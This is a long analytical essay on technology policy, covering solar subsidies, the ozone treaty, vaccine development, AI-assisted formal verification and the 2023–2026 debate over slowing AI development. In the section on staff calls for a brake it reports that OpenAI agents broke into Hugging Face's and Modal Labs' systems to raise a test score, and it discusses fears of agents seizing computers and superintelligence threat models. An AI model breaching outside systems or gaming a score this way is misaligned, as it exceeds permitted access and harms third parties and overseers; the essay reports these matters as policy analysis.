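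Solar power supplied 9% of the world's electricity in 2025, twice its share four years earlier, according to GreenTech Lead's *Global Solar Market Hits Record 664 GW in 2025*. The industry's *Global Solar Market Outlook 2026* (2026) forecasts that installations will fall by 8% in 2026, after China changed its market rules, but that total capacity will more than double by 2030. The push has made solar power a cheap substitute for fossil fuels, but they still supply more than half of the world's electricity, so it has not yet removed the danger they pose.

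### How much of the fall came from policy

The learning curve alone cannot show that subsidies made solar panels cheaper by increasing sales, which may lower prices. The link also runs the other way, because people buy more panels when prices fall, and some improvements would have come without subsidies.

*Demanding Innovation* (Gerarden, 2022) separates these effects with a model of competition among 15 solar panel manufacturers from 2010 to 2015, when panel prices fell by 75%. Without subsidies, people would have installed 51% less solar capacity even if panels had improved just as quickly. Manufacturers would also have invested less in better panels, which would have brought the reduction to 78%.

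A rough calculation gives the subsidies' share of the price fall. Total solar capacity grew about tenfold in those six years. Without 78% of the additions, it would have grown about threefold. If the price falls 26% with each doubling of capacity, tenfold growth lowers it by 63% and threefold growth by 38%, so subsidies would account for about two fifths of the fall. This estimate may be too high, because it assumes that sales alone caused the price to fall with each doubling. But it also leaves out the earlier subsidies that had built up the industry by 2010.

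Gerarden could observe one improvement directly, an increase in the share of sunlight that panels convert into electricity. That increase explains only 3 to 32% of the fall in production costs. Cheaper silicon and Chinese subsidies to manufacturers also lowered prices.

Gerarden also estimates that 86% of the extra panels resulting from innovation under German subsidies were installed outside Germany. German electricity customers thus paid for progress that mostly helped other countries. A government that counts only benefits at home will spend too little on such a push. But Germany did not need a treaty to begin, whereas if one country halts research on its own, the work may move abroad.

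### Why a temporary push can be enough

Subsidies are much easier to defend if they can end. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) works out when they can. In its model, scientists choose whether to improve clean or dirty technology, and each improvement builds on earlier ones. A larger market attracts them to the technology already ahead, while higher prices attract them to the one behind.

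If clean and dirty energy are close substitutes, market size has more influence on which technology scientists improve. Without intervention, they keep improving dirty technology, which has the larger market, and its lead grows until the environment collapses. A tax or subsidy can redirect them to clean technology. Once clean technology is far enough ahead, it has the larger market, and scientists keep improving it after the policy ends.

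Suppose dirty technology is twice as productive as clean technology, and research improves whichever one it focuses on by 5% a year. If a government redirects all research to clean technology immediately, clean technology catches up in about 14 years. If it waits ten years first, the gap grows to a factor of 3.3 and catching up takes another 24 years, so clean technology catches up about 20 years later than it would have without the delay.

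Acemoglu and colleagues recommend combining a carbon tax with research subsidies, because a tax high enough to redirect research by itself would do unnecessary economic damage. When they model two groups of countries, they find that action by the rich countries alone may be enough if clean products are good substitutes for dirty ones. If clean products are weak substitutes, the policy has to be permanent. If people need clean and dirty products together, only an end to growth prevents disaster in the model.

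This result applies only to safer technologies that can replace the dangerous ones. A household can switch from coal power to solar power and hardly notice, but better vaccines will not stop anyone from researching biological weapons. Governments may have to fund defences like vaccines for as long as the danger lasts.

### Fuel prices and car patents

In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) studied 3,412 companies and individuals with car patents to test whether prices redirect inventors. They classed patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and those on internal combustion engines as dirty.

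Fuel taxes differ between countries, and each company cares most about the countries where it expects to sell. Aghion and colleagues inferred those countries from where the company had patented its inventions before 1986, then followed its new patents until 2005. When the fuel price a company faced was 10% higher, it produced about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. A single tax can therefore speed up the safer technology and slow the more harmful one without officials having to choose which projects to fund.

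The evidence for a fall in dirty patents is stronger than the evidence for a rise in clean ones. In one comparison of three statistical methods, all three pointed to fewer dirty patents, but only the preferred method gave a clear increase in clean ones. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, 2022) supports the general finding, reviewing ample evidence that innovation responds to energy prices.

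Companies also tended to continue with what they knew. A company with 10% more past dirty patents later produced 5.6% more new dirty ones but only 1.4% more clean ones. Because of this habit, a mild push takes longer to work. In a simulation starting in 2005, the stock of clean inventions overtakes the dirty stock in 15 years if fuel prices rise permanently by 40%, but takes more than 25 years if they rise by 10%.

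Government research subsidies had no clear effect on clean patents. They did increase patents on more efficient combustion engines, which is what most of the money was for. Those engines burn less fuel per mile but also make combustion cars more attractive, so their effect on emissions is uncertain.

### Replacing the chemicals that destroy ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, looked for substitutes but stopped most of this work around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. It had found promising chemicals, but they would have cost several times as much as CFCs, and customers had no reason to pay more.

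The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and later amendments turned this into a near-total phase-out by 1996. Chemical companies brought substitutes to market within a few years. Many electronics companies found that they could clean circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning. Poorer countries received more time and money for the change, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that did not join.

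The limits on ozone-depleting chemicals created demand for substitutes, and having substitutes made governments more willing to tighten the limits. Scientists now expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

The hydrofluorocarbons used as replacements spare the ozone layer, but the one that became standard in refrigerators and cars traps more than a thousand times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2016 governments agreed to cut these chemicals too. Switching to them was still worthwhile because it gave people time to find better replacements, but a substitute chosen to solve one problem needs to be checked for other problems too.

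### A vaccine in eleven months

Scientists published the genome of the covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years to develop.

Governments saved much of this time by paying for several steps at once. A company normally waits for trial results before it prepares for mass production, because most experimental vaccines fail. Operation Warp Speed, the American programme, paid for factories or ordered doses in advance so companies could start production while the trials were still running. If a vaccine failed, the government lost money, but patients were no less safe.

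The programme backed six main vaccines based on three different technologies. If each had an independent 40% chance of success, backing all six would give a 95% chance (1 − 0.6^6) of at least one working vaccine. The true figure would be lower if one problem could cause several vaccines to fail, which was a good reason to use different technologies.

Earlier research also made this speed possible. Scientists had been developing messenger RNA vaccines for decades, and while studying MERS, a related disease, they had learned how to stabilise the protein that the vaccines would copy. Even so, about 1.5 million people had died of covid-19 by the day Britain authorised the vaccine. Money can greatly shorten the last stages of a project, but it cannot replace the research that has to come first.

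### Proofs that software will not crash

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification firm, reported an attempt to advance a defensive technology called formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program has some property, such as never crashing. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains that this used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most software. In a few weeks, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, produced proofs for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse).

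The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs and check for crashes. These tests can never try every input, because there are about 10^48 possible inputs only 20 bytes long, and a computer trying a billion a second would need more than 10^31 years. Anthropic and Theorem turned each test into a mathematical statement that the program exits normally on *every* permitted input, and Claude looked for a proof.

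Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to 180 million lines. No person needs to read them, because the core of Rocq, a proof-checking program, verifies each step. People still need to check that the proved statement is the one they want and that the mathematical model matches a real computer. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that these checks have become the hardest parts now that AI makes proofs easy to produce.

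EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the limits of the guarantee:

| What the proofs cover | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| 239 points at which tests feed data into the libraries | Other ways of using the same libraries |
| Every input under 64 megabytes | Larger inputs |
| Crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks | Wrong results that trigger none of these |
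| Programs that do one thing at a time on a modelled RISC-V processor | Programs that run several tasks at once, or on other processors |

The last limit matters because most personal computers and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported the first published proof covering the complete run of a Linux program on x86. This is only one program so far, but it suggests that the difficulty of modeling x86 is a temporary obstacle.

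### Foreseen dangers and unbuilt defences

Most of these pushes addressed a harm that people could already see, and engineers roughly knew how to make the replacement. Solar panels had powered satellites since the 1950s, and DuPont had its list of chemicals. Sandbrink and colleagues suggested that the approach may still work late in the spread of a harmful technology, and solar power and the ozone treaty support that view. These cases are weaker evidence that governments can prepare a defence against a danger before it arrives.

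Purchase subsidies cannot help a defence that nobody has invented, because there is nothing to buy. Paying for several attempts in advance, as Warp Speed did, works better in that case. But governments paid for covid-19 vaccines during a pandemic. After SARS disappeared in 2004, interest in vaccines against it faded, even though another coronavirus could still emerge.

The response to ozone depletion relied partly on foresight. Molina and Rowland predicted the depletion eleven years before scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole, and governments signed the treaty while researchers were still establishing the hole's cause. Quantum-safe encryption is a clearer example of foresight, because it was developed before any machine could break the encryption it replaces. In both cases, researchers knew from theory what a replacement had to do. Chemists needed compounds that would carry little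 or no chlorine to the ozone layer, and cryptographers needed problems that a quantum computer could not solve quickly. Funders have much less information to guide their choices when nobody can specify what a replacement must do.

### Backing the wrong project

Governments can also back the wrong company, even when the technology they promote succeeds. In 2009 the United States guaranteed a $535 million loan to Solyndra, whose tube-shaped solar panels did not need silicon, which was expensive at the time. The push for solar power then made silicon panels so cheap that Solyndra could not compete, and it went bankrupt in 2011.

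A feed-in tariff avoids that mistake because it rewards any company whose panels people buy. It still favours solar power over other clean technologies, and nobody can know what the same money would have achieved elsewhere. A carbon tax leaves the choice of technology to the market. A defence that hasn't been built may have no market, so funders have to spread their money across projects and expect some to fail. Because some failures are expected, one company's bankruptcy is poor evidence against the whole programme.

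### When protective research helps attackers

While attempting the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzz tests had missed, according to OpenNET (2026), a Russian technology news site. Some would have let an attacker write data to parts of a computer's memory where it did not belong. Claude prepared fixes, but an attacker with a similar AI model could look for the same bugs and exploit them on any computer without the fixes.

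A finished proof favours the defender much more than a search for bugs does. Suppose a software library has 20 dangerous bugs and a search has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all of them is 0.9^20, or about 12%, and an attacker needs only one that it missed. A proof rules out every bug of the kind it covers, as long as its model of the computer is right.

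The choice of what to publish also affects who benefits. Anthropic is releasing proofs for programs that needed no changes, which gives attackers little help. It is also releasing the statements that Claude could not prove. Other researchers can use these to continue the work, but attackers may also use them to decide where to look for flaws, since a proof can fail because the statement is false.

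Biology has no close equivalent of a finished proof. A study of which mutations let a virus escape a vaccine can help scientists design a better vaccine, but it also describes a more dangerous virus. A software company can often send out a fix within days, whereas even the fastest vaccine took eleven months to develop. Funders therefore have more reason to prefer defences that work without such knowledge, like cleaning indoor air, which removes a virus whatever its mutations.

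## The attempt to slow AI development, 2023 to 2026

Past halts held best when the people who stopped work lost little. AI companies would lose a great deal, because their models already earn them large sums and rivals would serve any customers they turned away. The attempt to slow AI therefore faces much worse conditions than the biologists of 1974 did.

### From a six-month pause to a worldwide ban

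In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter. The signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to use that time to write shared safety rules with independent experts. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

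No major laboratory announced a pause. Musk introduced his own AI company, xAI, that July, and Google released a competitor to GPT-4 in December. Even a company willing to pause would have had trouble working out where the limit was, because OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing power it used to train GPT-4 and there was no agreed measure of a model's power.

Governments did begin to act. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI's risks at a summit in Britain. President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs, though President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The letter may have helped, but the success of ChatGPT was probably reason enough for governments to take an interest.

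In October 2025 the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* made a different demand. It called for a ban on developing AI that far surpasses people until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable and the public strongly supports developing it. The ban would leave existing products on sale. But a company can't be sure in advance which training run will produce such an AI, and nobody has specified how to test whether either condition for ending the ban has been met. By contrast, the 1974 halt on gene splicing ended after seven months because biologists could agree on practical precautions.

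Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, no matter who built it. They want a treaty that puts advanced chips in monitored facilities and forbids anyone to own more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 outside them. In their view, governments would have to be ready to destroy a data centre that broke the treaty, even at the risk of war.

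The treaty would also outlaw research into more efficient AI methods, because a limit on chips alone would eventually fail. If training the largest model takes 100,000 chips and that number halves every year, eight chips would be enough in less than 14 years. The proposal follows from a belief that the step risk is close to 100%. Someone who puts it at 10% has much less reason to accept that much surveillance and that risk of war.

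### The companies' own staff ask for a brake

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argued instead that democratic governments should decide the pace. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa questioned whether Anthropic meant what it wrote and said there was no chance of a slowdown, partly because he thought Elon Musk would never agree to one.

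An accident that summer changed some minds. During a test of their hacking skills, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, felt the breach "viscerally" and that the company paused its model training. The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn* reports that OpenAI paused its testing while it better isolated its test systems, which would be a much smaller interruption than pausing training.

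In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", Fortune (2026) reported. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for a slowdown. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the signatories wanted the ability to slow down but did not call for using it yet. People who disagreed about whether to slow down at all could therefore easily sign the statement.

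### Four ways to limit the pace

The AI Futures Project, whose estimates Gan used in his model, had already proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That plan began with an international agreement. A week after the employees' statement, the group published *How to pace the US frontier*, which describes four options that the United States could carry out alone. The group put them together in less than a week and calls them tentative.

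| Option | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers | They can save up training data and make existing models cheaper to run |
| Fixed shares of computing power | At least 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes at the earlier, less dangerous stages |
| Older models for research | Only models trained at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Auditors have to recognise AI research when they see it |
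| Ceiling on risk | Less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month | Assessors have to estimate the risk while companies press them to lower it |

The group would start with the pause, because it needs little preparation, and then replace it with the second or third option. The group considers the fourth option ideal, but that option would take the longest to set up.

The second option deals cleverly with the overlap between safety and capability research. Auditors would check that the company had published the results and most of the code from its safety share, so they would not have to tell the two kinds of research apart. A company that used this share to improve its products would pay the whole cost and give the benefit to its competitors. But companies would also have reason to keep their best methods out of their safety experiments, which could make the experiments less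 useful. The group therefore suggests starting with a share of about 5% and raising it if the arrangement works.

The ceiling of 1% risk per month for each company is much looser than it sounds. Three companies at that ceiling would reach a total risk of 42% after 18 months, close to the 40% that the group thinks regulation could achieve. If regulation stretched the period to 30 months, the total could reach 60%, so a slower schedule needs a lower ceiling. One percent per month is also about 14,000 times the limit American regulators want for the risk of a catastrophic failure in an aircraft, which is one in a billion per flight hour.

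The obvious objection to acting alone is that China would catch up. The group replies that Chinese companies progress partly by training on the outputs of American models and using American algorithms, so slower progress in the United States would leave them less to copy. If American companies meanwhile improved their security, the most powerful models would later be harder to steal. This argument holds only if the companies use the time for security, and it weakens as Chinese laboratories rely more on their own research.

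The group is confident that strict limits should begin by the time a company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to impose strict limits now, but all favour trying out milder ones.

### Amodei's case for slowing down now

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on 12 September for slower improvement in AI capabilities. He still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers had no good use for the time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do these things, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them would greatly reduce the danger. Bostrom prefers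 a late pause for much the same reason.

Amodei gives two reasons for acting now. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI helps to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is the Hugging Face break-in. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

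Amodei's argument about 2023 is stronger for alignment research than for lawmaking. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he complains that AI can change radically in the several years Congress may need to act. A pause in 2023 would have given Congress more time. He would probably answer, as he says in the same essay, that legislators had little idea what to regulate before the dangers were visible. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, and the record partly supports Amodei, since Congress passed no general AI safety law in the years it did have.

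His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators:** Companies let independent evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help judge whether models and training methods are safe.
- **Coordination among democracies:** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support.
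- **Global coordination:** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Evaluators come first because no company can trust a rival's promise to slow down without a way to check it. Banking offers a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work inside banks.

### Who agreed, and what they stood to gain

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the call within hours, according to Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed, and Washington called the warnings a hoax. In *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, White also found policymakers around the world divided.

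All of these people have money at stake. Huang's company sells chips, which customers would need less urgently during a slowdown. A leading company loses ground if it slows down alone but keeps its position if everyone slows down, and new competitors may find strict rules harder to afford. A company that is behind gains if the leaders wait. Agreeing in public also requires nothing of the signers until a rule applies. Their endorsement is therefore weak evidence of what they would do, though this doesn't show that they are insincere or that their arguments are wrong.

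Anthropic's interests drew the sharpest criticism. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The central complaint, as reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026), was that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also objected that in February 2026 Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

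The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. Some were safety researchers and others want AI to develop faster, so they agreed more that Anthropic was inconsistent than on what it should do instead. Over 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the Center for AI Safety's own newsletter, *AISN #86*.

Amodei answered part of this criticism twelve days later in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field, but argues that it can also move others towards safer practices. He says, for example, that rivals adopt a practice once recruits tell them they chose Anthropic because of it. This may well work for practices that require little sacrifice, but is less likely to work for a long delay, which gives rivals a chance to win customers.

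### What has become of the three steps

The first step has progressed furthest. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and at the end of September six companies and President Trump signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the commitments as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names the companies as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and reports that the White House was considering making the commitments legally binding.

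These commitments concern supervision, so a company can keep them without slowing AI development. Kanchwala points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that they also create no binding rules. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* reports that Trump also backed building more data centres on the same occasion, which would allow faster progress.

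The accord was still a change for an administration that had promoted deregulation. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), officials privately admitted by July that they could not leave AI entirely alone, because fears of cyberattacks had already led them to improvise restrictions on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A June order called for voluntary government reviews of advanced models, and Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that officials finished the review procedure by the August deadline. But they planned to show it only to selected companies (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Outsiders therefore cannot judge how strict the reviews are.

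AI companies that agreed to slow development together could break American competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Safety is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it could prohibit competitive bidding because low bids might lead to unsafe structures. Amodei accepts that some useful agreements would need government support, and Altman told an interviewer that a slowdown must not feel like collusion. Companies can legally lobby for a law that slows all of them, and Congress could exempt a safety agreement. But Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that AI legislation has largely stalled. He expects more activity after Democrats take control of both chambers in January, though the White House may resist.

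Pachocki has proposed a method that may not require an agreement. Each company would individually promise not to exceed certain levels of capability until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. He would base these "common limits" partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts new text in the first stage of its training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers loss a good candidate for tracking progress. Unlike a limit on computing power, a limit on loss also accounts for better training methods.

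In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief scientist agrees that shared measures would help, but notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code (Kaplan, 2026). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its successor o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities (Lorica, 2026). A limit on loss alone could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

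After a summit in September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). When Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, December 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no written statement of this agreement (November 2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*).

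Neither promise would limit the pace of development. The incident channel may be the more useful result for now, because rivals who learn about each other's accidents can come closer to agreeing on the danger. The think tank IFP recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for AI that automates AI research and to prepare ways of verifying compliance.

Other leaders have set broader aims. On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, November 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always stay in control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November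 2026) says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on oversight, disclosure and independent checks. Both proposals are too recent to have produced an agreement, and a year of negotiation would be long if AI advances as fast as Amodei fears.

### Fourteen days and six weeks

Anthropic has also slowed some of its own work. On 30 November it announced that after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research that makes future models more capable. Safety and security researchers may use it immediately. This is differential technological development within one company, since people doing protective work can use the best model two weeks before those doing the work that creates the danger.

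Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) contrasts the company's 14 days with the 60 to 90 days he recommends for everyone. Suppose each model could help produce a better one in 90 days, or in 14 days if progress sped up. The table shows how long each cycle would last if the company did no capability research while it waited.

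| Rule | Wait after training | 90-day cycle becomes | 14-day cycle becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own rule | 14 days | 104 days | 28 days |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days | 150 to 180 days | 74 to 104 days |
| AI Futures Project's third option | About 270 days | 360 days | 284 days |

A fixed wait therefore matters more the faster self-improvement becomes. This design is sensible because it slows research little if fears of rapid self-improvement turn out to be wrong. But the table overstates the delay, since researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait. If that model is nearly as good, 14 days will hardly slow them.

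Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if progress on safety was inadequate. The company is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work and has paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves the software that detects misuse.

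Anthropic's six-week delay applies only to one model's pretraining, and its other research can continue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). Researchers could use the six weeks to find better ways to train and make up some of the lost time in January.

METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Stopping all work for six weeks would slow Anthropic, but its progress over the year would still be much faster than before, because the remaining 46 weeks would bring about as much progress as 92 weeks at the old rate.

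Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The lead over Chinese companies may be smaller. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (December 2026) calculates from test scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available models, so six weeks would be half of that lead.

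The company's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is poor evidence, since other news may have moved the price, but it does not support the idea that shareholders make even a short delay impossible.

### Has anything slowed?

Companies kept releasing stronger models that autumn. In October, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, ranked Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon first (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*), and by November it was testing OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before announcing its pause on releases. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of a set of real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When researchers introduced the test in October 2025, the best AI agent completed 2.5%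 to that standard.

Companies finish models months before releasing them, so releases would not yet reveal a slowdown that began in September. Pretraining loss is a more direct measure of the research. In November OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, measured on its own unpublished code. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, the loss fell more in the nine months to November than in the previous four years.

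This does not mean that AI became useful seven times as fast, and there are less alarming explanations. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then released the accumulated improvements together. If so, part of the acceleration is catching up and should fade. The data also come from one company, and only a few of the 13 models are recent.

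Broader measures of capability do not show the same break. On 5 December, METR researchers suggested that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which would affect capability tests but not loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR offers this only as a hypothesis.

Observers also disagree about what caused Anthropic's acceleration. METR's researchers credit much of it to help from AI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, another pseudonymous writer points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to explain it. The cause then was probably reinforcement learning for reasoning, and Anthropic may have had the same speed-up a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise dates an acceleration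 to the arrival of reasoning models, although one of its four measures shows none.

The case for slowing down depends partly on why AI progress sped up. If a new training method produced a single jump, progress will settle at a higher but steady rate. If AI is speeding up its own development, the rate may keep rising, and waiting between generations of models would address the cause directly.

Google DeepMind's experience supports the calmer view. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, Decrypt, October 2026). A month later, however, DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini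 releases*, The News International, November 2026). Both statements can be true if AI's help offsets the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

None of these measures shows a slowdown. Their results range from no acceleration in progress to a large one. Anthropic's delay began too recently to affect them. Its first real test will be whether the company extends it in January if its safety work is unfinished while competitors continue.

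### What the public wants

In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI is developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. AP-NORC normally interviews at least a thousand adults from a panel that NORC recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. The margin of error is usually three or four percentage points, which is too small to explain the 56-point gap.

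People answer differently when a question names a policy. In April 2023, after the open letter, the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed about 2,400 American adults and estimated that 51% supported a pause on AI research and 25% opposed it. Around the same time, YouGov polls that worded the question differently found 58 to 61% support.

In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults, 64% thought either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. This total combines people who want a condition with people who want a permanent ban, so support for either position alone is lower than 64%. The institute also campaigns for such a ban, which is a reason to look closely at the survey's wording.

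Someone who tells a pollster that AI is developing too fast may be thinking of jobs, schoolwork, data centres or human extinction. Pollsters can't tell from that answer whether the person would limit research or only products, how much growth they would give up, or whether they would still want a slowdown if China continued. Majority support for a slowdown also doesn't show whether a six-week delay makes AI safer, which depends on what researchers do with the time.

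Polls are better evidence about consent. Häggström would accept a risk to everyone's life only if a solid majority of the world's population supported taking it. Americans are about 4% of that population, and most of them seem uneasy with the present pace of AI development.
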